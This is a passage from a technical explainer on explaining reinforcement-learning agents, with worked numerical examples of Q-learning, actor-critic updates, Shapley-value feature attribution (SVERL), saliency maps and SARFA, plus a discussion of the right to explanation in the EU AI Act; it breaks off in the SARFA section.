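# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent: its single actions, its whole policy, or its value estimates

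## Agents, policies and value estimates: what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used it for board games, robotics, energy management and steering stratospheric balloons. Many agents store what they learn in neural networks that nobody can read directly, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make these agents' decisions understandable to people. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, notes that few studies in the field existed before 2017, the year the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI.

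A person might want several parts of an agent explained, and a small example can show them. A hospital robot stands at a junction with a parcel. The short way crosses a floor that is often wet. Eight times in ten, the robot delivers the parcel at the next step and receives a reward of 10, and two times in ten it falls and receives −10. The long way leads to a dry hallway and brings no reward at first. In the hallway, the robot can keep left or right, and on either side it delivers the parcel for a reward of 10.

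### From reward to expected return

At each step the agent observes a state, which consists of features such as a position or a distance. It takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards in it is a trajectory. (Strictly, the world may contain more than the agent observes. In a maze, to take an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the same view of a door may fit many different places.)

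The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it makes an agent prefer to finish sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. In the robot example, γ is 0.9, so the long way has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the short way has a return of 10 or −10, depending on the floor.

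A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose that the robot's policy is to toss a coin at every choice. Its expected return from a state is the return it would in fact get on average from there under that policy, and the expected return of an action is the same average once the agent has taken that action:

$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid a_t = a,\; s_t = s]$$

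The short way has an expected return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and the long way has 9, so the coin-tossing robot's expected return at the junction is 7.5. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, A(s,a) = q(s,a) − v(s). It is +1.5 for the long way and −1.5 for the short way. A single trip can easily mislead, because a successful run across the wet floor returns 10, which is more than the long way ever returns.

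Rewards also tend to arrive well after the action that earned them. Credit assignment, a problem Marvin Minsky raised in 1961, is working out which earlier actions or experiences are responsible for a later reward. In the hallway, the reward of 10 comes right after the choice between left and right, but that choice made no difference because both sides have an expected return of 10 and an advantage of zero. The result depended on the turn at the junction one step earlier, which earned no reward at the time. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar toy problem to separate credit from optimality. Every later action in it is part of an optimal policy, but none of them contributes to the result. The survey found that researchers agree on the informal idea of credit but not on a formula for it. Its table lists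 nine different measures of an action's influence, including the advantage.

### How an agent arrives at a choice

The figures 6, 9 and 7.5 are facts about the robot and its building, but the robot has no access to them. It has to learn a value estimate from its trips, and this prediction of expected return can be wrong. In the literature, "value function" may mean either the true average or the learned approximation of it. Below, lowercase v and q stand for the true quantities and capital Q for the estimate. A Q-value is the estimate for taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards.

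Q-learning is the classic method that works through such estimates. After each step the agent corrects one entry in its table, by the rule that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. The agent therefore corrects one estimate partly by using another, and the effect of a reward spreads backwards through the table one step per visit.

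Let α be 0.5 and let every estimate start at zero. The robot goes the long way twice, keeping left both times, and then crosses the wet floor once without falling.

| Q-value | After trip 1 (long) | After trip 2 (long) | After trip 3 (short, no fall) | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, short way | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Junction, long way | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Hallway, keep left | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

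On the first trip the junction entry stays at zero, because the hallway's estimate was still zero when the robot entered it. On the second trip the hallway's estimate is 5, which raises the junction entry to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The lucky crossing then sets the estimate for the short way to 5.

A trained Q-learning agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value in its current state, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) calls extracting the policy greedily. After three trips, the robot's greedy choice is the short way, with a Q-value of 5 against 2.25 for the long way, though the long way is actually better, at 9 against 6. More trips down the long way would raise its estimate towards 9, which is why such agents take some actions at random while they learn. Until then, "it chose the short way because that had the higher Q-value" correctly describes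 the robot's computation but doesn't show which way is better. In larger tasks, a neural network replaces the table, as in the well-known Deep Q-Network (DQN), and the agent still chooses the action with the highest estimate.

An actor-critic agent learns two models instead of one. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters and it makes the decisions; the critic, as *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes it, is a model that evaluates them. During training the agent shifts the actor's parameters θ in proportion to

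$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

The update makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. Suppose the robot's actor has a single parameter θ and takes the long way with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at 0, so this probability starts at 0.50. The critic's estimate for the junction is 7.5, and a trip by the long way returns 9, which is 1.5 above the estimate. The gradient of the log-probability at θ = 0 is 0.5, so with a step size of 1, θ increases by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the probability of taking the long way rises to 0.68.

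A single trip gives only a noisy estimate of the advantage. Some papers, including *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), define the advantage as the return of one trip minus the value of the state. By that definition, a successful crossing has an advantage of +2.5 and a fall has an advantage of −17.5. Over many trips, these average to the −1.5 worked out above.

After training, the robot uses only the actor to choose at the junction. The critic's value estimates shaped the actor's parameters but are not used in the choice itself, whereas a Q-learning robot compares its value estimates every time it chooses. An explanation that cites a value estimate therefore describes a step in the decision for a Q-learning robot, but part of the training history for an actor-critic robot.

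### Three things to ask about

A visitor who sees the robot turn into the long corridor may ask why it went that way just now. That question is about a single action. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy ten more robots would rather know how the robot chooses routes across all the states it meets, which is a question about the policy. An engineer may ask where the entry of 5 for the wet floor came from. In the worked example it came from one lucky trip, and the question is about a value estimate and the credit assignment behind it.

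The thing to be explained is distinct from the information that explains it. The philosopher Carl Hempel called them the explanandum and the explanans, and Rachum and colleagues call them the explanation target and the explanation source. The same item can serve as either. Q-values are the source when someone cites 5 against 2.25 to explain a turn at the junction, but they become the target when someone asks why the estimate is 5. HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, uses value estimates to help a person understand the policy. It picks out states with large gaps between Q-values and shows the person what the agent does there.

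Rachum and colleagues cite Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König's warning that researchers in explainable AI routinely propose methods without defining what those methods should explain, which makes it hard to compare two methods on the same phenomenon.

### How surveys sort the field

Reviewers classify this work differently, and Saulières says there is no consensus on a taxonomy. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers up to 2024, sorts them first by what they explain (the policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action) and then by how they explain it. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in a survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide 49 papers into those about feature importance (the immediate context of an action), those about the learning process and the decision problem, and those about the policy level (long-term behaviour).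 Bekkemoen reviewed 189 studies and ten earlier reviews, and separates agents that are interpretable in themselves from two kinds of added explanation. Other reviewers borrow the categories that researchers use for classifiers.

Rachum and colleagues arrived at five targets of explanation by pooling three surveys that sort methods by target. The surveys were one by George Vouros from 2022, a 2024 successor to the Milani survey, and an earlier version of Saulières's.

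| Target | A question of that kind about the robot | Surveys with such a category | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did it take the long way on trip 137? | All three | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which moments of trip 137 decided how it ended? | Saulières | 11 |
| Policy | How does it choose routes in general? | All three | 192 |
| Objective | What is it optimising? | Vouros | 3 |
| Learning | How did training lead to this policy? | Milani | 17 |

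Actions and policies account for 297 of the 328 entries, about nine in ten. So most researchers in the field probably describe their work as explaining one or the other, and few set out to explain an agent's objectives or its training.

The count of 192 against 105 is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how papers are classified. Many researchers build policies that a person can read, such as decision trees or short programs. A reader can also see from such a policy why the agent takes each action. Saulières classifies this work under policy, reasoning that the readable policy is the main product and the action explanations follow from it. That decision determines where 88 papers in the survey go. In 2022, Milani and colleagues put the same sort of work under feature importance and called the policy level, where they had nine papers, "less-studied". Moving their dozen papers on readable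 policies to the policy level would give it 21 papers and leave feature importance with 15, reversing the order of the two.

Rachum and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that readers may disagree about which question a method primarily answers. They also left out work whose main aim is to build trust, verify safety or summarise policies, and including the policy summaries would have made the policy row even larger. The three surveys are not independent samples either, because Saulières drew on the papers in twelve earlier surveys, including those of Vouros and Milani.

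The bottom two rows are closest to questions about value and credit, and they probably understate the interest in them. Only one survey in the pool had a category for objectives and only one had a category for learning, so the other surveys had to put papers of either kind in different categories. One example is reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into one part for each kind of reward so that a person can see what the agent is trading off. Milani and colleagues put it under the learning process and the decision problem, while Rachum and colleagues give it as an example of explaining an action.

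## Three explanations of the same agent, worked in numbers

One way to see how much the target matters is to keep the method the same and change only the target. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a method that allows this, and Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extended it. The method, SVERL, is a form of feature attribution: it gives each feature of a state a score for how much it contributed to some quantity. (Saliency maps, which draw such scores as a heat map over an image, are a better-known form.)

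SVERL can divide three quantities among the features: the probability of an action ("behaviour"), the expected return from the agent's choices (the outcome), and a prediction of that return (a value estimate, as the term is used above). The 2023 SVERL paper presented the outcome as the target that earlier researchers had missed, and argued that attributions of a value function have no relation to how an agent acts or performs. The 2025 paper kept that view but made prediction a target in its own right.

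### Sharing credit among features

The mathematics comes from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered a set F of n players and a function f(C) that gives the payoff of every possible group C of them. The Shapley value of player i is the average amount that i adds on joining, over all the orders in which the players could arrive:

$$\phi_i(f) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)\bigr]$$

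Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A vote needs a majority to pass, so any two parties can pass it together, but no party can pass it alone. If the parties join one at a time, the second to join always creates the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as each party with 49.

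Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to f(F) − f(∅), the difference between the payoff with all the players and the payoff with none.
- Linearity: if two games are added together with weights, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two games.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
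- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.

Nullity is the requirement that ties a player's credit to what that player adds. It doesn't follow from the other three requirements, efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all the players satisfies those three and still gives credit to a player who adds nothing.

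In SVERL the players are the features of one state. With only two features there are two orders of arrival, and the formula reduces to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(\{1\}) - f(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(\{1,2\}) - f(\{2\})\bigr]$$

### What hiding a feature changes

To use the formula, one has to decide what f(C) means when some features are missing. A trained policy takes a complete state as its input and has no defined output for half a state. One could train a new agent without the missing feature, but that agent would be solving a different problem and might have little in common with the original. One could also feed the policy a placeholder value, but nothing in its training taught it what the placeholder means. Beechey and colleagues choose to average over the states that the agent might be in, given what is still visible:

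$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here s_C stands for the visible feature values, and p^π(s′|s_C) is the share of the agent's time in states with those values that it spends in state s′. If two equally common states have those values, and the agent turns right in one and left in the other, the probability of a right turn is 0.5. The paper proves that this averaged policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only the visible features.

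The same kind of averaging gives three games, which differ in what they leave alone.

| Game | Quantity to share out | What hiding a feature changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Probability of action a in state s | The action probabilities in s | The original policy; returns play no part |
| Outcome | Expected return from s | How the agent acts whenever it is in s | How it acts in all other states, the environment and the rewards |
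| Prediction | Value estimate for s | What the forecaster knows about the state | How the agent acts everywhere, including in s |

The forecaster in the prediction game may be the agent's own critic or an outside observer who uses information the agent does not. In the outcome game, a feature gets credit only through its effect on the agent's choice in that state. Rachum and colleagues point out that a feature can therefore play a large part in how the environment works and still get zero credit. For example, a parcel's weight might determine how often the hospital robot falls but get no credit because the best route is the same at every weight.

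### Two road signs

The main example is a driverless car that follows road signs. Each sign has two features, an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the arrow points left and the distance is 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives.

Every action has a reward of −1, arrival adds 10, and there is no discounting. The return is −1 + 10 = 9 from the second junction and −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 from the first. Turning left at the first junction would also have given a return of 8, because that route is equally long. Turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map and ended the trip with a return of −1. The car passes each junction once per trip, so it makes half its decisions at each.

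Take the action "right" at the first junction. With both features visible, its probability is 1. With only the arrow visible it is still 1, because the car meets a right arrow only at this junction, and the same goes for "10 miles". With neither visible, the car could be at either junction and the probability is 0.5. The arrow's credit is therefore

$$\phi_{\text{arrow}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

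and the distance also gets 0.25. For the action "left" at the same junction, each feature gets −0.25.

To explain the outcome, suppose the car has no sign at the first junction and tosses a coin. Both turns return 8, so the coin toss loses nothing and neither feature gets any credit. At the second junction, a coin toss has an expected return of ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4. Either feature alone restores this to 9, so each gets a credit of ½(9 − 4) + ½(9 − 9) = 2.5.

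For the prediction, the car drives as usual and only the forecaster lacks information. A forecaster who can't see the sign expects 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Either feature reveals the junction. At the first junction, seeing either feature lowers the forecast to 8, so each feature gets ½(8 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8) = −0.25. At the second, it raises the forecast to 9, so each gets 0.25.

| Junction and target | Both visible | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Credit to each feature |
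|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, action "right" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First, outcome | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First, prediction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Second, action "left" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second, outcome | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Second, prediction | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the same sign gets positive, zero and negative credit, and all three figures are correct. The first is positive because the sign accounts for the right turn. The second is zero because the car would have done equally well without the sign. The third is −0.25 because, to a forecaster, the sign is evidence that the car still has some way to go, not because the sign did the car any harm. Someone who looked only at the second junction, where all three figures are positive, might easily conclude that they measure the same thing.

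### Games where the answers diverge

The gap between outcome and prediction is more striking in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) than in the road-sign example, where one junction happens to offer two equally good routes. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is zero from every position. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Each of the nine squares is a feature, and all nine get exactly zero credit for the prediction, because the result never varies and so no square helps to predict it. For the outcome, the opponent's two squares get the most credit, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

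The reverse also happens. In a small grid where moving north is always best, the return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. Knowing the row lowers the predicted return for a lower square from 8.5 to 8, so the row gets an attribution of −0.5 for the prediction. But the agent moves north whether or not it can see the row, so the row gets an attribution of zero for the outcome.

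These examples undermine an existing practice. Engineers working on traffic signals and emergency control of power grids had applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to their agents' value functions. The resulting scores explain the agents' value estimates, but they give no grounds for conclusions about why an agent acted as it did or which sensors it needs.

A feature's credit for the action can differ from its credit for the outcome too, even when the agent has one clearly best move. In one square of another 2023 grid, the horizontal position adds more than the vertical position to the probability of the best action. The two positions get equal credit for the outcome, because knowing the horizontal position also makes the worst action more likely. A feature can even get negative credit for the outcome. In a five-square grid from the 2025 paper, the agent moves east from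 square 1 and north from every other square. Square 2 shares a row with square 1, so an agent in square 2 that knows only its row has a 1 in 3 chance of moving east by mistake, compared with 1 in 7 if it knows nothing. Its expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5, and the row gets a credit of about −0.17.

In one episode of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the three explanations first differ and then agree. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1. After each guess, the agent learns how many letters are in the right place and how many are in the code but in the wrong place. The code in this episode is AB.

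The agent first guesses AA. The features that show an empty board get large positive credit for this action because they identify the situation in which the agent plays AA. They get no credit for the outcome because every opening guess is equally good. Their credit for the prediction is large and negative because an empty board indicates the start of the game, where the expected return is −1, the lowest of any state.

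The clue is that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. The agent guesses BA. The clue gets large positive credit for the action and for the outcome, because it rules out half of the possible codes. It gets large negative credit for the prediction, because it leaves a coin toss with an expected return of −0.5, whereas a clue of zero would have left only BB and an expected return of 0. After the second wrong guess only AB remains, and the features of that guess and its feedback get high credit for the action, the outcome and the prediction.

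The explanation of a prediction can also match the agent's action perfectly. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, the agent tries to reach a total of 10 or more and may re-roll either die. With a 3 and a 6 showing, the 3 gets a credit of −0.22 for the prediction, the 6 gets +0.23, and the best policy re-rolls the 3. In all 36 combinations, a die has negative credit exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. A researcher who tested only this game could reasonably think that explaining the prediction is enough to explain the action.

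### Credit for a feature the policy doesn't use

The road-sign calculation above gives the distance 0.25 for the right turn even if the car's policy depends only on the arrow. This happens because the calculation averages over the junctions where a car might see "10 miles", and the car turns right at the only such junction. In this method, called conditional averaging, the visible features restrict what the hidden ones could be.

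The alternative is marginal averaging, which keeps the visible features and fills in the hidden ones from any state the agent visits, as though the features were independent. With only "10 miles" visible, the arrow is then right half the time and left half the time. A car that follows the arrow turns right in half of these cases, so the probability is 0.5, the same as with nothing visible. The credits become

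$$\phi_{\text{arrow}} = \tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

For the outcome at the second junction, the arrow gets 5 and the distance 0, instead of 2.5 each. This looks like a better description of a car that follows arrows, but the calculation requires running the policy on two signs the car never sees, one with a left arrow and 10 miles and the other with a right arrow and 2 miles.

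How much this matters becomes clear if the car runs on a neural network. Let p be the probability that it turns right at the impossible sign "left, 10 miles", and q the probability that it turns right at "right, 2 miles". The marginal credits for turning right at the first junction are then

$$\phi_{\text{arrow}} = \tfrac14(1+q-p), \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac14(1+p-q)$$

A network that follows the arrow has p = 0 and q = 1, so marginal averaging gives credits of 0.5 and 0. If the network follows the distance, p = 1 and q = 0, and the credits swap. The two cars drive identically on every real trip, so the difference in credits comes entirely from what they would do at signs that don't exist. Conditional averaging gives both cars the same credits, 0.25 and 0.25.

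Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averaging. They argue that a policy's response to a state that can't occur has no clear interpretation. They also argue that neural networks tend to use every feature at least a little, so marginal averaging's guarantee of exactly zero credit for unused features matters less than it seems. Those who favour marginal averaging reply that a feature with no effect on the output should get no credit. The Shapley conditions can't decide between the two methods, because each defines a different game and the Shapley value is the only fair division in each game.

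The better choice probably depends on what the person asking needs. Conditional averaging shows how informative the sign is about what the car does on its usual roads. It doesn't faithfully show which part of the sign actually affects what the car does. An engineer worried about someone turning an arrow round would want to know p, even if the resulting sign is strange. Beechey and colleagues say that their scores do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

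The authors' own work shows how easy that warning is to forget. In 2023 they examined a simulated taxi and found that its vertical position mattered much more to the outcome than its horizontal position. They gave a sensible explanation: the taxi had to avoid penalties for trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two positions. They now say that their discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some combinations of features. People can apparently find a convincing explanation for a set of scores even when the labels are swapped.

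They handled a similar temptation better in Minesweeper, where a player opens squares and tries to avoid hidden mines. Unopened squares with mines under them had negative outcome credit, perhaps because seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They tested this explanation by calculating how much each square contributed to the probability of opening that same square. The contributions were positive, as they would have to be if the explanation were right.

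### What the calculation costs

An exact explanation needs a value for every subset of the features, and each value is an average over the states. The number of terms therefore grows as 2ⁿ × |S|, with n features and |S| states. The authors' Minesweeper board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so one explanation takes roughly 11 billion terms. They describe this as near the limit of exact calculation, and even for this board they estimated the returns for the outcome game by simulated play. Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 features, whereas a camera image has thousands.

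In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) replace most of this work with learning. They train one neural network to estimate f(C) for any state and any subset of features, and a second to output the Shapley values directly. On a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. The second network was less accurate when it learned from the first network's estimates than when it learned from exact values, because errors in the estimates carried over. A variant that needs less computation drops the first network and instead draws one random state that fits the visible features. In the action game, this halved the training time and removed the carried-over error.

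The largest version tested has 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. Training stabilized reliably after about a million updates, but nobody can compute the true values at that size, so its accuracy is unknown. A low error for the second network would show only that it reproduces the first network's estimates. There is also no general proof that training the outcome game's network converges, because it learns in the same way as a DQN agent.

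In the one explanation Beechey and Şimşek show from the largest game, the most influential features are three recent guesses that together determine the letters of the code. A redundant first guess and the empty rows have almost no influence. They suggest that this fits a logical strategy but caution against reading too much into it. The caution is justified because they used conditional averaging, which would give the same scores to any policy that makes the same guesses in the same states, however it arrives at them. They have not yet tested whether the scores help people. Continuous states, such as speeds and angles, remain difficult because the agent's past experience includes too few examples of them.

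### How the three targets relate to action, policy and value

SVERL's three targets only partly match the three questions about the hospital robot. The action game addresses the visitor's question about a single turn. The prediction game addresses part of the engineer's question about a value estimate. It can show which features raise or lower the estimate, but it can't show that an entry of 5 came from one lucky trip, and unlike reward decomposition, it doesn't divide the estimate by kind of reward. The outcome game matches none of the three questions, because it concerns the return that the agent actually gets, which is neither a choice nor an estimate. None of the games deals with credit assignment in the usual sense, since they divide credit among the features of the present state and not among earlier actions.

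The manager's question about the whole policy is still unanswered, because every score so far applies to a single state. Averaging the scores for the road signs or the prediction over all the states that the agent visits would not answer it, because each feature's average is zero. For the road signs, the arrow's credit for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. For the prediction, it is −0.25 and 0.25. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average is zero for every feature and every policy if each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it. The scores in these two games measure departures from an average over those same states, so they cancel out.

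Outcome scores don't have to cancel, because their baseline is the return of an agent acting without information in that one state. In the road-sign example, the arrow's average score is (0 + 2.5)/2 = 1.25. The authors leave open whether such a figure is useful. In their 2023 paper, they instead hide a feature in every state at once, measure the loss in return, and average that loss over starting states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. In a small grid, this gave 1.43 for the horizontal position and 0.64 for the vertical one. These numbers measure how much the performance of the whole policy depends on each feature, but the manager can't learn from them how the robot chooses its routes.

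Rachum and colleagues propose a change that would come closer. They would keep the calculation but replace expected return with a measure of some recurring behaviour, such as how readily a car tailgates. The scores would then show how much each feature contributes to the tailgating. The researchers argue from the structure of the method that this would work, but they have not built it.

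## The case for explaining single actions

Most people who meet the hospital robot have a narrower question than the manager's. The visitor, for example, expected it to take the shorter route and wants to know why it didn't.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. Their questions are also contrastive, meaning that they want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

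Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that equally well. The visitor's question could also have several foils. If the foil is the short way, the answer might be that the floor was wet. If the foil is a second robot that took the short way a minute earlier, the answer might be that the two robots learned from different trips.

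A foil also makes the explainer's job easier. Lipton argues that the explainer need only find a difference between the fact and the foil, and can leave out the causes they share. A program that identifies small animals can justify "beetle rather than spider" by citing six legs. It needn't mention wings or eyes, even though six legs alone don't make an animal a beetle.

This supports answering questions about particular actions, but it gives less support for putting them ahead of other questions. Miller chose to focus on explanations of particular events, arguing that users lose trust when they can't understand the decisions they see. The review therefore can't show that people want these explanations more than general ones. Miller also reports the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations to build a stable model they can use for prediction and control. A single answer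 about one turn may not give them such a model.

### The legal demand

People also complain, appeal and assign blame case by case. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they have no idea why a company made it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right of this kind. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision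 taken".

The systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes one group on that list, critical infrastructure, which includes safety components for road traffic and electricity supply. The right would therefore probably not cover many of the traffic-signal and power-grid agents that engineers have tried to explain with SHAP.

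The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave it as 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the Act became generally applicable on that day, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so it seems to be in force already. But it covers only high-risk systems, so people probably can't make much use of it until the classification rules apply. Even then its effect may be small. A commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that a similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, overshadows it.

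Article 86 also supports explaining individual cases more than it supports explaining individual actions. A credit-scoring program typically produces one output per applicant, so explaining the case means explaining that output. If a reinforcement-learning agent handled a benefits claim in twenty steps, the decision would result from all twenty, and its main elements might come from a document the agent requested at step three. An explanation of the last step alone could easily miss them.

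### Perturbation saliency, step by step

A single action has a practical advantage as a target, because a researcher can change the input and run the original network again, without building a simpler model of the whole policy. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with agents that play Atari video games. Each agent is a single network that takes in screen images and produces both the actor's action probabilities and the critic's value estimate. To explain one choice, the researchers proceed as follows:

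1. They pick a point on the current frame and blur the area around it. The blur fades out with distance, so it leaves no hard edges that the network might treat as a new object. In Pong, blurring the ball smears it out and makes its position uncertain.
2. They run the network again on the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
3. They take half the squared change in the policy's output as the score for that point.
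4. They repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 runs for a frame of 80 × 80 pixels, and draw the scores over the image in blue.
5. They make a separate map in red from the change in the value estimate.

With I for the original frame, I′ for the blurred one and V for the critic's value estimate, the two scores are

$$S_\pi = \tfrac12 \lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12 \bigl(V(I) - V(I')\bigr)^2$$

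The two maps often differ. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, the trained actor's map highlighted the ball and the paddle, while the critic's map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent was about to tunnel through the wall and score many points.

Maps like these can reveal faults that nobody would notice by watching an agent play. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents with hint pixels at the top of the screen that showed an expert agent's next move, and others with random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their play, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. This is good evidence for the method because the researchers knew in advance which agents had been given hints.

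They had no such check when they interpreted their Pong agent. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beat a predictable opponent. That may be true, but a claim about what the agent would do in other situations needs an experiment to confirm it.

### Two changes with the same score

A simple example shows a weakness in the scoring formula. Suppose an agent has two actions, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and blurring a region changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. The score is ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09. The region clearly matters to the first action, which is no longer the more likely one.

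Now suppose there are three actions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the agent takes the first. Blurring a region changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The score is again ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09, even though blurring the region changed only the probabilities of the two actions that the agent didn't take.

(These sums use probabilities for simplicity. Greydanus and colleagues use logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities, because they gave sharper maps. This doesn't remove the problem. With the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, the first change scores 0.40 and the second 1.92.)

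*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) avoids this mistake by measuring only the Q-value of the chosen action. The method paints over one object at a time, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, and records how much that Q-value falls. But an object can raise or lower every Q-value at once. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess. White's best move is to put a bishop on b6, where it traps Black's queen and a rook. White's own queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White does next, so both earlier methods mark it as important.

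### Specificity and relevance

Puri and colleagues designed a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to correct both errors. They assume that the agent takes the action â with the highest Q-value. For each feature, SARFA removes it from state s to get an altered state s′ and measures how the Q-values change relative to each other.

Specificity means that the change should hurt the chosen action more than the others. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

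$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Removing the white queen lowers all the Q-values by about the same amount. The shares hardly move, and Δp is close to zero.

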